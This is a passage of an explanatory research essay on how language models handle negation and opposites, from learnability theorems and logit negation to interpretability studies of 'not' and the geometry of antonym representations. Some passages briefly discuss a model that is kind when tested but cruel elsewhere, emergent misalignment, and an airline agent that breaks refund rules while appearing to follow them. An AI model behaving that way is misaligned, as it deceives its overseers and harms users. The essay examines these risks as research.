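Johnson corrects several common misreadings of the theorem. It is about collections of languages, and any single language is learnable, because a learner that always answers "English" has learned English. Whether a collection is learnable depends on how its languages overlap, not on how complex each one is. The theorem applies to every learner, whatever its memory or biases. For example, a learner that always prefers the smallest language consistent with what it has heard will never settle on L∞.

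Knowing exactly which sentences belong to a language also means knowing which do not. A learner that cannot find the boundary of a concept has therefore not learned its complement, although it may still be very good at producing examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) proves that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner that sees only positive examples can reach a point after which every sentence it produces is new and valid. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that this is possible because a generator only has to stay inside some safe part of the language. Similarly, an assistant could consistently write kind replies without having learned the boundary between kind and unkind ones.

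A model that stays in the safe part of a language can miss most of the rest. For example, a model that only ever writes "I am a language model" makes no mistakes but covers almost nothing. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that, for most collections of languages, a large class of models cannot learn from positive examples alone to cover the whole language without ever producing an invalid sentence. This holds even when the examples are random rather than chosen by a hostile teacher. If the model also gets negative examples, it is possible for every countable collection.

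False statements are a more direct example of a complement. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a detector trained only on true statements typically cannot learn to recognise false ones, but that it can if its training also includes labelled false statements. Even generation may be less practical than Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result suggests. *Language Generation* (2025) shows that there is no computable limit on how many examples a learner may need for context-free languages, a class that includes many simple grammars.

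These theorems set a standard of perfection that chatbots aren't expected to meet. A model that only needs to be approximately right can learn a lot from which phrases are missing. If a phrase should appear in one sentence in 1,000, the chance that it is absent from 10,000 random sentences is only about 1 in 22,000. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes that whether children learn language without corrections is disputed.

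Pretraining lowers the probability of every token that did not come next, whether it is a good synonym or a mistake. It therefore cannot directly distinguish a wrong token from an acceptable one that the writer happened not to choose. Preference training can, because it includes rejected responses. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that such feedback may be crucial for reducing false output without narrowing the range of what a model writes.

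Gold's problem also affects the complement much more than the opposite. The web has plenty of cruelty, so a model can learn cruelty from positive examples instead of inferring it from where kindness ends. This makes the opposite easier to learn, but it weakens the argument from sign changes, since a model that has learned the two concepts separately doesn't need to get one by negating the other.

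### Negating a text generator

A classifier with two answers, such as "kind" and "not kind", is easy to negate by changing the sign of its score. If a score of u gives "kind" a probability of 90%, −u gives it 10%. A text generator chooses among many tokens, so changing the sign of its logits has a very different effect.

Suppose a user says they have failed an exam, and a model has only three possible next tokens:

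| Next token | Logit | Probability | Negated logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sorry" | 3 | 0.880 | −3 | 0.001 |
| "pathetic" | 1 | 0.119 | −1 | 0.007 |
| a stray bracket | −4 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.992 |

The negated model writes the stray bracket 99% of the time, and its probability of writing "pathetic" falls from 12% to under 1%. Negating the logits makes each token's new probability proportional to 1/p, where p is its old probability, so the least likely token becomes the most likely. If "sorry" and "pathetic" were the only tokens, negation would have swapped their probabilities, as it did in the classifier. But a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them make no sense at any given point in a sentence.

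The same is true of whole replies. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. Most sequences that are not kind replies are therefore gibberish, and a procedure that picked among them uniformly at random would almost never write an insult. OpenAI's sign bug produced fluent text only because the training still penalised drift from the original model.

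A simple way to get fluent unkind text from a negated kindness classifier is to sample replies from an ordinary model and keep the first one that the classifier does not label as kind. A cruelty classifier would find cruel replies in the same way. The extra program is short, but it may have to run for a long time. If the model writes the desired type of reply with probability p, the program needs 1/p attempts on average, and each additional bit of surprisal doubles that number. A surprisal of 6.64 bits requires about 100 attempts, and 13.3 bits requires about 10,000.

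This method works because it separates the judgement of kindness from the knowledge of how to write. Changing the sign of the whole output reverses both. Anyone who claims that a generator is one sign away from its opposite therefore needs to say which part of the generator changes sign.

### What training is likely to find

Even if a negated concept has a short description, training won't necessarily find it. The best argument that it will comes from research on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to compute simple functions. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes an experiment in which Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave networks random weights and, without training them, looked at which yes-or-no functions they computed. The networks favoured simple functions. With seven yes-or-no inputs there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, so if all were equally likely,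 any particular simple function would almost never appear.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue that this bias explains why trained networks do well on new data, since real data also tend to follow simple patterns. The title of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) refers to the same idea. If networks are biased toward short descriptions, and the complement of a known concept has a short description, it might seem that training should often lead to the complement.

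But a network's starting weights usually treat a concept and its complement exactly alike. Suppose the last layer of a network computes

f(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₘhₘ(x),

where the h's are features that earlier layers have computed, and the network answers yes if f(x) is above zero. Developers commonly draw the starting values of the w's from a bell curve centred on zero. Weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 are then exactly as likely as −2, 1 and −0.5, which turn f into −f. Every network that computes f has a twin, equally probable, that computes −f. The prior probabilities of f and −f are therefore equal, however complicated f is.

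This argument assumes that the last layer has no bias, a constant it adds to every score. A constant of +1 would favour yes. A constant equally likely to be positive or negative would preserve the symmetry.

Simplicity alone therefore cannot favour either concept, so the choice depends on the training data. The data distinguish the two immediately, because f and −f give opposite labels to every text. After 1,000 correctly labelled replies, f has made no mistakes and −f has made 1,000, whereas random guessing would have produced about 500. So −f fits the data worst of all, even though it is the closest function to f in description length.

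More worryingly, a model could learn a function that agrees with f on every training example and reverses its answers elsewhere. Such a model would be kind in every situation its developers had tried and cruel in others. The training data cannot rule this function out. But its description must include both f and a rule for when to switch, so it is longer than the description of f alone. A bias towards simplicity therefore counts against it unless the rule is very short.

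The short description would be more useful to someone who deliberately retrained the model with the labels reversed. The network could keep all its features and change only the last layer's weights, which might be only 100 out of a million. Learning the reversed concept should therefore take far less work than learning the original from scratch. It would still take some training, because w has to pass through zero as it moves from 3 to −3, and at zero the network can't tell kind from unkind.

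The symmetry also applies only before training begins. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights that already reflect a great deal of human text, so experiments are needed to determine which outcomes it tends to produce. These include experiments on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

### Traits that a model already knows

Nardo's argument assumes that a developer must do the hard work of specifying a character's traits. For common traits, pretraining has already done most of that work. A base model's training text includes vast numbers of kind and unkind people, so a short prompt is enough to elicit either trait. Asking for kindness first does not obviously make unkindness any easier to elicit, because the model already had both concepts.

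If 5% of the characters that a base model might write are unkind, "unkind" has a surprisal of 4.3 bits. A description can't be shorter than zero bits, so nothing a developer does can save more than 4.3 bits. The invented character with 20 traits took 260 bits to describe, and an earlier description of its inversion could in principle save nearly all of them.

For a common trait such as kindness, the evidence of kindness from training could easily increase the number of bits needed to specify an unkind reply by more than a shared definition saves. In that case, a user who wanted an insult could get one more easily from the base model.

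The probability that a model is cruel differs from its skill at cruelty, though. An assistant that has learned to notice what upsets people may be cruel very rarely but unusually skilled at it. Fiction gives no firm reason to expect the two to rise together, since many children's stories set a very good hero against a fairly harmless villain. An experiment that counted only how often a model was cruel would miss a change in its skill.

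The cheapness argument is more plausible if training gives a model information it lacked. Suppose an airline trains an assistant on forty unpublished refund rules. The base model was not trained on these rules, so it could not write a convincing agent who breaks every one while appearing to follow them. The trained assistant has the information needed to do this. If the argument is right, training on the refund rules should make it much easier to get an agent who systematically breaks them, while training for ordinary kindness should do little to make a cruel agent easier to get.

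## How do models process the word "not" in a prompt?

Language models often repeat the answer that "not" in a prompt should exclude. For example, a model asked to name a city that isn't the capital of Spain might answer "Madrid". A model that knew the capital could avoid this mistake by finding "Madrid", ruling it out and picking another city. Researchers who have studied models' activations describe a process that only partly resembles ruling something out.

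### How often models ignore "not"

This weakness is older than chatbots. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) asked models to fill in the missing word in sentences such as "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...", and found that the models did not distinguish between them. For *CONDAQA*, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) collected 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. They also had people write three more versions of each passage, for example by paraphrasing or removing the negation. The best model answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 91% for people. But it answered a question correctly for all four versions of a passage only 42% of the time, compared with 81% for people, so some of its correct answers probably did not depend on the negation.

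Newer models still make this mistake. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?" They took the questions from six benchmarks covering facts, logical puzzles and pictures, and negated each question in up to four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They counted how often a model that had answered the plain question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

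Across eight models, this repetition occurred in 37% to 71% of cases. Gemma 3-27B, an open model from Google, had the lowest rate and Llama 3.1-8B the highest. The rates for two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were about 40% and 52%. Within the Gemma family, the rate fell with size, from 61% for the model with 4 billion weights to 53% for 12 billion and 37% for 27 billion.

When models did change their answers, 87% to 98% of the new answers, depending on the model, were the right kind of thing, such as another city. Models usually choose from a small, sensible part of the complement of "Madrid", which also includes unrelated words such as "umbrella".

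Models were also more likely to repeat an answer if they had been confident in it, though how much more likely varied by model. This fits poorly with the idea that knowing a concept makes its negation easy. Models also had favourite replacement answers, and they were especially likely to fail when the favourite was the answer they had to avoid. For example, a model that usually says "Paris" when asked for a city that isn't the capital is especially likely to fail on "What is not the capital of France?" Yoon and colleagues found this pattern in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

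However, people rarely ask what is not the capital of India, and a model might reasonably take "not" for a mistake. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the questions for grammar and ambiguity, but it was instructed not to judge whether they sounded natural. Some of the repeated answers may therefore be guesses about what the user meant. That can't be the whole explanation, because models make similar mistakes with ordinary phrases such as "an animal that is not an amphibian". The comparison also left out the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may do better.

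The wording of a negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether the negation is a prefix, like "un-", or the separate word "not". *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) includes a scenario in which a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. Open-source models endorsed firing every time, whether or not the prompt contained a simple negation.

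Yet some models seem to understand "not" in a consistent way when a puzzle requires careful reasoning. Suppose Ann goes to a party if Ben doesn't, and Ben goes if Ann doesn't. Logicians have several formal readings of "not", which treat circular rules like these differently. *Not What You Meant* (2026) finds that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol default to the same reading when the prompt doesn't specify one. It therefore seems unlikely that models repeat "Madrid" because they don't understand negation at all.

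### How "not" reaches the answer

Each layer of a model has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which then transforms each token's vector separately using thousands of units called neurons. To find out which parts affect the model's answer, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Another tool, the logit lens, turns a vector from a middle layer into scores for tokens, as if the model had stopped at that layer.

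Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used both tools. They first tested six base models, each with roughly 7 billion weights, on 648 pairs of simple prompts. For example, one prompt might be "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the other would replace "not" with "indeed". After "not", the model should give a higher logit to "dog" than to "frog". The models preferred the right answer in 92% to 97% of the prompts with "indeed", but in only 45% to 58% of those with "not", where random guessing would give 50%.

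However, replacing "indeed" with "not" shifted the model's preference in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, so the models were not guessing at random. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by 5 logits after "indeed" and by 1 logit after "not", the odds in favour of "frog" fall from about 148:1 to less than 3:1, but "frog" remains the more likely answer. A test that scores only the final answer would miss this shift.

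Intermediate versions of the model OLMo 2 also suggest a systematic bias. Early in training, the model's accuracy on the negated prompts fell sharply, then recovered. It was probably learning to link "amphibian" with "frog" whether or not the word "not" came first, since random guessing would not produce such a fall.

Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, first moves information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the vector at "amphibian" whether "not" had come before it. Around layer 14, attention heads carry the combined information to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its next token. Disabling attention around this layer sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.

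The logit lens gives an idea of what these heads output. When the prompt contained "not gas", their output favoured "solid". For "not in Asia" it favoured "America", and for "not located near the ocean" it favoured "inland". Zhou and colleagues call this construction, because the model builds a representation of "not Y" that favours particular alternatives. In suppression, by contrast, the model only makes words related to Y less likely. They found evidence of construction in over 80% of examples and of suppression in over 30%.

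The 80% figure comes from a fairly lenient test. Another language model checked the ten most favoured tokens in each of nine layers, and an example counted if even one of those 90 tokens was relevant. The figure is a share of examples, so it doesn't measure how strongly each process affects the answer. Still, the heads' output has a causal effect, and "solid" and "inland" are hard to explain by suppression alone.

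These alternatives are also much narrower than what the negated phrases literally cover. "Not gas" includes liquids as well as solids, and "not in Asia" includes Africa. The model seems to represent "not Y" partly through a typical contrast to Y, much as English speakers often take "not happy" to mean "unhappy". If "not kind" works the same way, it might lead a model towards whatever its training text most often contrasts with kindness, which could well be cruelty.

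Later heads then partly reverse this effect by promoting words that usually go with "amphibian". To test this, the researchers blocked heads from attending to any tokens except the first and the current one. Doing this from layer 17 onwards raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. A similar change raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 45.2% to 65.9%. These figures slightly overstate the improvement because the researchers picked the starting layer that worked best on the same prompts. About a third of the answers were also still wrong. But the results show that the models had information about "not" that later layers overrode.

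### Weakening one answer and promoting another

Yoon and colleagues also looked for the mechanism, mainly in Gemma 3-12B, starting with questions where the model had changed its answer. Here too, "not" acts indirectly. Its effect passes through words such as "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11 and reaches the end of the prompt in layers 22 to 25. Patching the direct path from "not" to the last token hardly changed the model's preference.

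Adding "not" to a prompt changes the vector at the end of the prompt in much the same way for very different questions. In layer 22, the cosine similarity between each change and the mean change averaged 0.853, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Subtracting the mean change from the vector restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The researchers call this shared direction the negation signal. It marks the presence of "not", so it differs from a direction that runs from "kind" to "cruel".

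The signal doesn't say which answer to give instead. Later parts of the model use it to change three things:

- Some attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%.
- Others attend more to words such as "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the right category.
- Certain neurons promote the model's favourite candidates in that category, such as "Paris".

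The neurons tend to promote similar candidates even when the original answers differ, so a model can fail when the candidate they promote is the answer it should avoid. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts of human negation, in which people first think of the original answer and then use it to decide what to exclude. In the model, information about the original answer hinders negation more than it helps.

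When the model fails, the same changes occur but are weaker. The head that reduced its attention to "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases reduced it only from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures. That might matter because the changes have to overcome the original answer's lead. Suppose "not" lowers the logit of "Madrid" by 5 and raises that of "Paris" by 1. If "Madrid" was ahead by 4, "Paris" now wins, but if "Madrid" was ahead by 10, it still leads by 4.

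Strengthening the changes fixed some failures. In a set of questions that the model had failed, doubling the effect of negation on 256 selected neurons cut the share of repeated answers from 100% to 58.6%. Removing what five heads retrieved from words such as "Spain" cut it only to 94.9%. The researchers did not find that these heads supported the original answer more strongly in failures than in successes. The cause of the correlation between confidence and repetition is therefore still unclear.

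The evidence for a single negation signal is also weaker outside the Gemma family. Subtracting the signal at layer 24 left Llama's answers almost unchanged, and Qwen3.5-9B gave the original answer in only 11.6% of cases.

### Construction or suppression?

In both accounts, information about "not" reaches the end of the prompt through other words, and the model weakens the original answer while promoting alternatives. Negation has some effect even when the final answer is wrong. Both studies also point to the same part of Llama 3.1-8B. Zhou and colleagues found that attention around layer 14 mattered most in the base version, and Yoon and colleagues found that removing the negation signal had its largest effect at layer 13 in the version trained to follow instructions.

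Construction is the main process in the amphibian prompts, whereas suppression seems to matter more in the questions about capitals. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the effect of negation on the 256 neurons in successful cases, the original answer became about 3,900 times less likely on average. The alternative also became about three times less likely, so the model's preference for it grew only because the original answer's probability fell much further.

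The prompts could explain much of this difference. "An animal that is not an amphibian" names a category with an obvious contrast, and there is no single answer that the model must avoid. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has one forbidden answer, Madrid, which isn't in the prompt and which the model would normally retrieve with confidence, so suppressing it matters more. The methods also differ, and counting recognisable words in a list of tokens cannot show how much each process changes the probabilities.

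The studies also explain failures differently. One attributes them to later attention heads that work against negation, and the other to a correction that is too weak. These explanations are compatible, since a correction can be too weak because something else counteracts it. But one repair probably wouldn't suit both kinds of prompt. Blocking later attention helped a lot with the amphibian prompts, while cutting off five retrieval heads barely helped with factual questions. The studies also used different kinds of models, with base models given the amphibian prompts and models trained to follow instructions given the factual questions.

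### Training a model to change its answer

If the correction is too weak, training might strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues propose a method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which takes the change in logits that "not" already causes and enlarges it:

target logits = plain logits + β × (negated logits − plain logits), where β is at least 1.

Suppose the plain question gives "Madrid" a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6, and adding "not" changes these to 9 and 7. The change is in the right direction, but "Madrid" still has the higher logit. With β = 4, the targets are 6 for "Madrid" and 10 for "Paris", so "Paris" now leads by 4, as "Madrid" did originally. ALiT uses the smallest β that makes the new lead as large as the original one, up to a limit of 20, so a more confident original answer needs a bigger correction.

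ALiT leaves a token's logit unchanged if it is the same with and without "not", whatever β is. For example, a stray bracket with a logit of −4 in both cases stays at −4. Despite its name, the method does not flip the sign of every logit, which would produce gibberish. The training also penalises changes to the model's answers to plain questions.

The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B on negated questions from one benchmark, PopQA, and tested it on new questions from PopQA and on the other five benchmarks. They compared ALiT with three existing methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of alternative answers. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer an alternative answer over the original. In each cell below, the first figure is for PopQA and the second for the other benchmarks.

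| Training | Answer changes (%) | New answer is the right kind (%) | Variety of answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 / 46.9 | 99.7 / 96.6 | 90.9 / 80.1 |
| ALiT | 96.6 / 85.0 | 99.9 / 97.6 | 86.5 / 76.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 / 86.5 | 100 / 99.1 | 8.0 / 39.1 |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.95 / 89.4 | 54.0 / 57.7 | 75.2 / 84.5 |
| DPO | 100 / 99.2 | 42.8 / 52.6 | 73.6 / 83.7 |

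Unlikelihood training and DPO almost eliminated repetition on PopQA, but about half of the new answers were the wrong kind of thing. One might expect this from training that mainly makes an answer less likely. Unlikelihood training only teaches the model to avoid "Madrid", and most other outputs are not cities. DPO also provides an alternative, "Paris", but it rewards only the gap between the two answers, which the model can widen by making "Madrid" less likely without making "Paris" more likely.

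Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite problem. Variety is the share of answers other than the most common one, so a score of 8% means that the model gave the same stock reply about 92% of the time within each kind of question. When that reply was the one to avoid, fine-tuning lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%. ALiT raised it to 40.2%, which reduced the problem of favourite answers but did not solve it.

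ALiT had little effect on the model's general abilities, lowering its average score on four standard tests from 78.0% to 77.7%. It succeeded by amplifying a change that the model was already making, which supports the view that the model had some ability to process "not" but used it too weakly.

### Instructions that begin with "do not"

People more often use "not" to tell a model what to avoid than to ask for something like a city that isn't the capital of Spain. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) examined prompts that programmers had written into their code and found at least one negative instruction in about 31% of them. Nearly all of these instructions restricted how to do a task rather than defining the task itself.

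Models often follow instructions to avoid particular words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using several related words. Gemma 3-4B avoided the forbidden words in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention them, and in 91.2% when the prompt listed them. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% when it could reason in writing first, but only 72.2% when it could not. Reasoning presumably lets a model detect a forbidden word before it writes its final description.

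Software can also enforce a ban by setting the forbidden tokens' logits to minus infinity. This raised Gemma's success rate to 98.5%, because it doesn't depend on how the model processes "not". However, this method can ban only specific words, not a concept such as cruelty.

Taboo leaves a model plenty of room to write around a word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, made the task harder by demanding one-word answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One prompt asked for the capital of France and told the model not to use the word "Paris". For each of 2,500 prompts, Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the forbidden word without the ban. With the ban, the model still used the word in 5% of samples when P₀ was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. The overall relationship was roughly

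probability of breaking the ban = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model of preferences.

If the model was certain to say "Paris" without the ban, this formula gives a 45% chance that it will still say the word with the ban. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve. Among prompts where P₀ was at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average when it worked, but by only 0.19 when it failed. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a ban fails only if the word stays likely.

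Successes and failures diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In failures, the feed-forward networks in those layers promoted the forbidden word more strongly, and attention suppressed it less. This fits the finding that later layers can override "not", but it suggests that feed-forward networks contribute more to the failures than Zhou and colleagues concluded.

Telling a model not to mention a word might also make the model more likely to mention it. Psychologists have found that telling people not to think of a white bear can make them think of one. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested for the same effect in nine open models with prompts that said "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They report that X became more likely immediately after the instruction, especially when the following text was about a related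 topic.

But their main measure compares the probability of X soon after the instruction with its probability after the longest stretches of other text. A model may well assign any word a higher probability soon after reading it, so this comparison cannot show that the ban made X more likely than it would have been without one. One of the largest models they tested, gpt-oss-20b, showed almost no rebound even by this measure.

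Rana's experiment is a better test because it compares the same question with and without the ban. The ban made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, mostly when the word was already unlikely. So the ban sometimes backfires in that model, but most failures happen because it is too weak. Rana also checked a popular explanation for the failures, that the model attends more to the forbidden word than to "do not". The model did so in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes.

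When a prompt tells a model not to discuss a concept, the model's activations still contain that concept even if the model obeys. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect concepts in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers could detect a forbidden concept more easily than one that the prompt never mentioned. This is expected when the prompt names the concept, but a similar effect appeared when the prompt only described it. At the last token, the trace of the forbidden concept was strongest in the first few layers and then faded. The trace lasted into later layers when the prompt asked the model to discuss the concept.

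The forbidden concept also influenced what the model wrote. For example, a model that avoids the word "knife" when describing a kitchen might still write about chopping. Someone who wants no hint of knives in the description may therefore do better not to mention them in the prompt.

Telling a model what to do instead may also help. Programmers often give AI coding agents their rules in a file called AGENTS.md. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) finds that agents followed prohibitions less often than direct instructions in two combinations of agent and model, one of which used Claude Sonnet 5. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) also suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y". Models in that study followed over 99% of the rules that matched their usual way of writing code, but noticeably fewer of those that went against it.

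The effect of the word "not" is hard to separate from that of a model's habits. People rarely forbid something that a model wouldn't do anyway, so prohibitions tend to be harder to follow than other instructions, however they are worded. A fair test would ask for the same unusual behaviour twice, once as a prohibition and once as a positive instruction.

### Probabilities for a claim and its denial

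If a model gives a 70% chance that it will rain tomorrow, it should give a 30% chance that it won't. Comparing the two probabilities is a simple test of whether the model treats a denial as the complement of the original claim. A model that subtracted the first probability from 100% would always pass, even if its forecasts were poor.

Models often violate the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's probabilities systematically violate rules of this kind, in a pattern similar to people's. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) gives further examples of models violating this particular rule.

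One way to measure the inconsistency is to ask how much a trader could earn from it. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to rain and also a 60% chance to no rain. If it is willing to pay 60 cents for each of two bets that pay a dollar, it will spend $1.20 on both and get back exactly $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a more refined version, in which the trader earns a logarithmic score for correcting the model's forecasts. If the model gives a claim the probability a and its denial the probability b, the trader's guaranteed profit is

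−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The profit is zero when a and b add up to 100%. If both are 60%, it is about 0.04. If they are 95% and 25%, they also add up to 120%, but the profit is about 0.09. The measure is stricter near certainty, where a small change in probability can mean a large change in the odds.

The same method gives a compromise between the two forecasts. If a model assigns an 80% chance to rain and a 40% chance to no rain, the second figure implies a 60% chance of rain. The trader's corrected forecast is about 71%.

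How inconsistent a model appears depends on how researchers obtain its probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the average violation for Qwen3.8-27B was 0.293 when the probability came from the model's first output token, but 0.122 when the model stated a number. For Jev, a model designed to return decisions with probabilities, the violation was 0.064. Most of Jev's remaining error came from agreeing too readily with individual statements. Such a model tends to overestimate the probability of both "it will rain" and "it will not rain", so the two probabilities add up to more than 1.

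Some developers hope to remove this inconsistency through training. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a proposal by the organisation LawZero for Scientist AI, a system whose training would penalise inconsistent probabilities. Consistency alone would not make the system well informed, since a forecaster that answers 50% to every question is perfectly consistent.

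## Are opposites stored as one direction with two signs?

If a model stores "kind" and "cruel" as the two ends of one line in its activations, changing the sign is enough to get from one to the other, as Nardo's argument assumes. If it stores them separately, cruelty needs its own description. Researchers can look for such lines and push a model's activations along them to see how its behaviour changes. Some opposites seem to share a line, but the far end of a line is often not the opposite people would expect.

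### Concepts as directions

The idea that concepts are directions became popular through word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words before a model's layers process them. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", so the step from male to female is about the same for monarchs as for people in general. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the more general claim, known as the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that networks represent features of their input as directions, so that an activation is a sum

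x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …,

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. If "kind" and "cruel" share a direction, kind text has a positive x and cruel text has a negative one.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version seems false, because language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute but predicts little, since finding a direction for one feature in one model doesn't show that other features or models have one. Researchers would therefore have to test each model separately to learn whether it represents kindness and cruelty as opposite signs of one direction.

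Researchers can find a direction by running a model on a hundred kind replies and a hundred cruel ones, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting one average from the other. They can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and labels it "kind" if the sum is high enough. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that these methods produce different kinds of object, even though both are lists of the same length. The difference between averages is a step from one place to another, while the probe's weights are used to measure where an activation is. If we changed one coordinate's units so that its values doubled, the step along it would double, but the probe's weight on it would have to halve to keep the sum the same. Weights that detect kindness well may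 therefore be a poor guide to producing it.

The choice of examples also matters. "Kind minus cruel" is the exact negative of "cruel minus kind" in any model because of how subtraction works, so a better test is to compare each trait with neutral text. If "kind minus neutral" and "cruel minus neutral" have a cosine similarity near −1, the traits lie on opposite sides of neutral along one line. If the similarity is near 0, the model stores them separately. The similarity could also be positive, since kind and cruel replies are both more personal than neutral text such as a list of exam resit dates.

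### What opposites have in common

Words with opposite meanings tend to appear in the same contexts. People write about happy and sad days, people and feelings, so a model that learns from context will give "happy" and "sad" similar vectors. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) studied this with word pairs from WordNet, a large database of English words. In the middle layers of three models, cosine similarity barely distinguished antonyms from synonyms. Yet a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached 98% accuracy on antonyms at its best layer, compared with 74% on synonyms. The model clearly encodes which words are opposites, but this has little effect on how similar their vectors are overall.

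Suppose the vector for "hot" is t + s and the vector for "cold" is t − s, where t represents the shared idea of temperature and s, which is perpendicular to t, marks the end of the scale. If t is three times as long as s, the cosine similarity between "hot" and "cold" is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. Changing the sign of the whole "hot" vector gives −t − s, whose similarity to "cold" is −0.8, because this reverses t as well as s. To get "cold" from "hot", the model has to reverse s and leave t unchanged.

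Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, notes that modern language models don't seem to have a single direction for antonymy, and cites earlier work suggesting that the dimensions on which antonyms differ vary from pair to pair. Adding the same vector to every word could not turn each one into its opposite. If adding a vector v to "hot" gave "cold", adding v again would move further from "hot", but the opposite of "cold" should be "hot". Finding an opposite is more like reflection, since reflecting twice returns the original word, but this still requires choosing a plane to reflect across.

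### Two features on one line

A network may put two features on the same line to save space. Each layer of a model has only a few thousand dimensions, and the model may need to represent many more features than that. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a network fits in more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This works best when the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

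Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, x₁ and x₂. It can store x₁ − x₂ and recover the features with two neurons that replace any negative number with zero, a common operation called ReLU. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the other computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁):

| x₁ | x₂ | Stored number | Recovered x₁ | Recovered x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
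| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The network recovers both features perfectly unless they occur together. Features that sit at opposite ends of a line like this are antipodal.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress and reconstruct artificial features. When a network had two dimensions for five features, and each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions and dropped the fifth. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the five features formed a pentagon. In tests with pairs of features that were never active at the same time, the networks put the members of each pair at opposite ends of a line.

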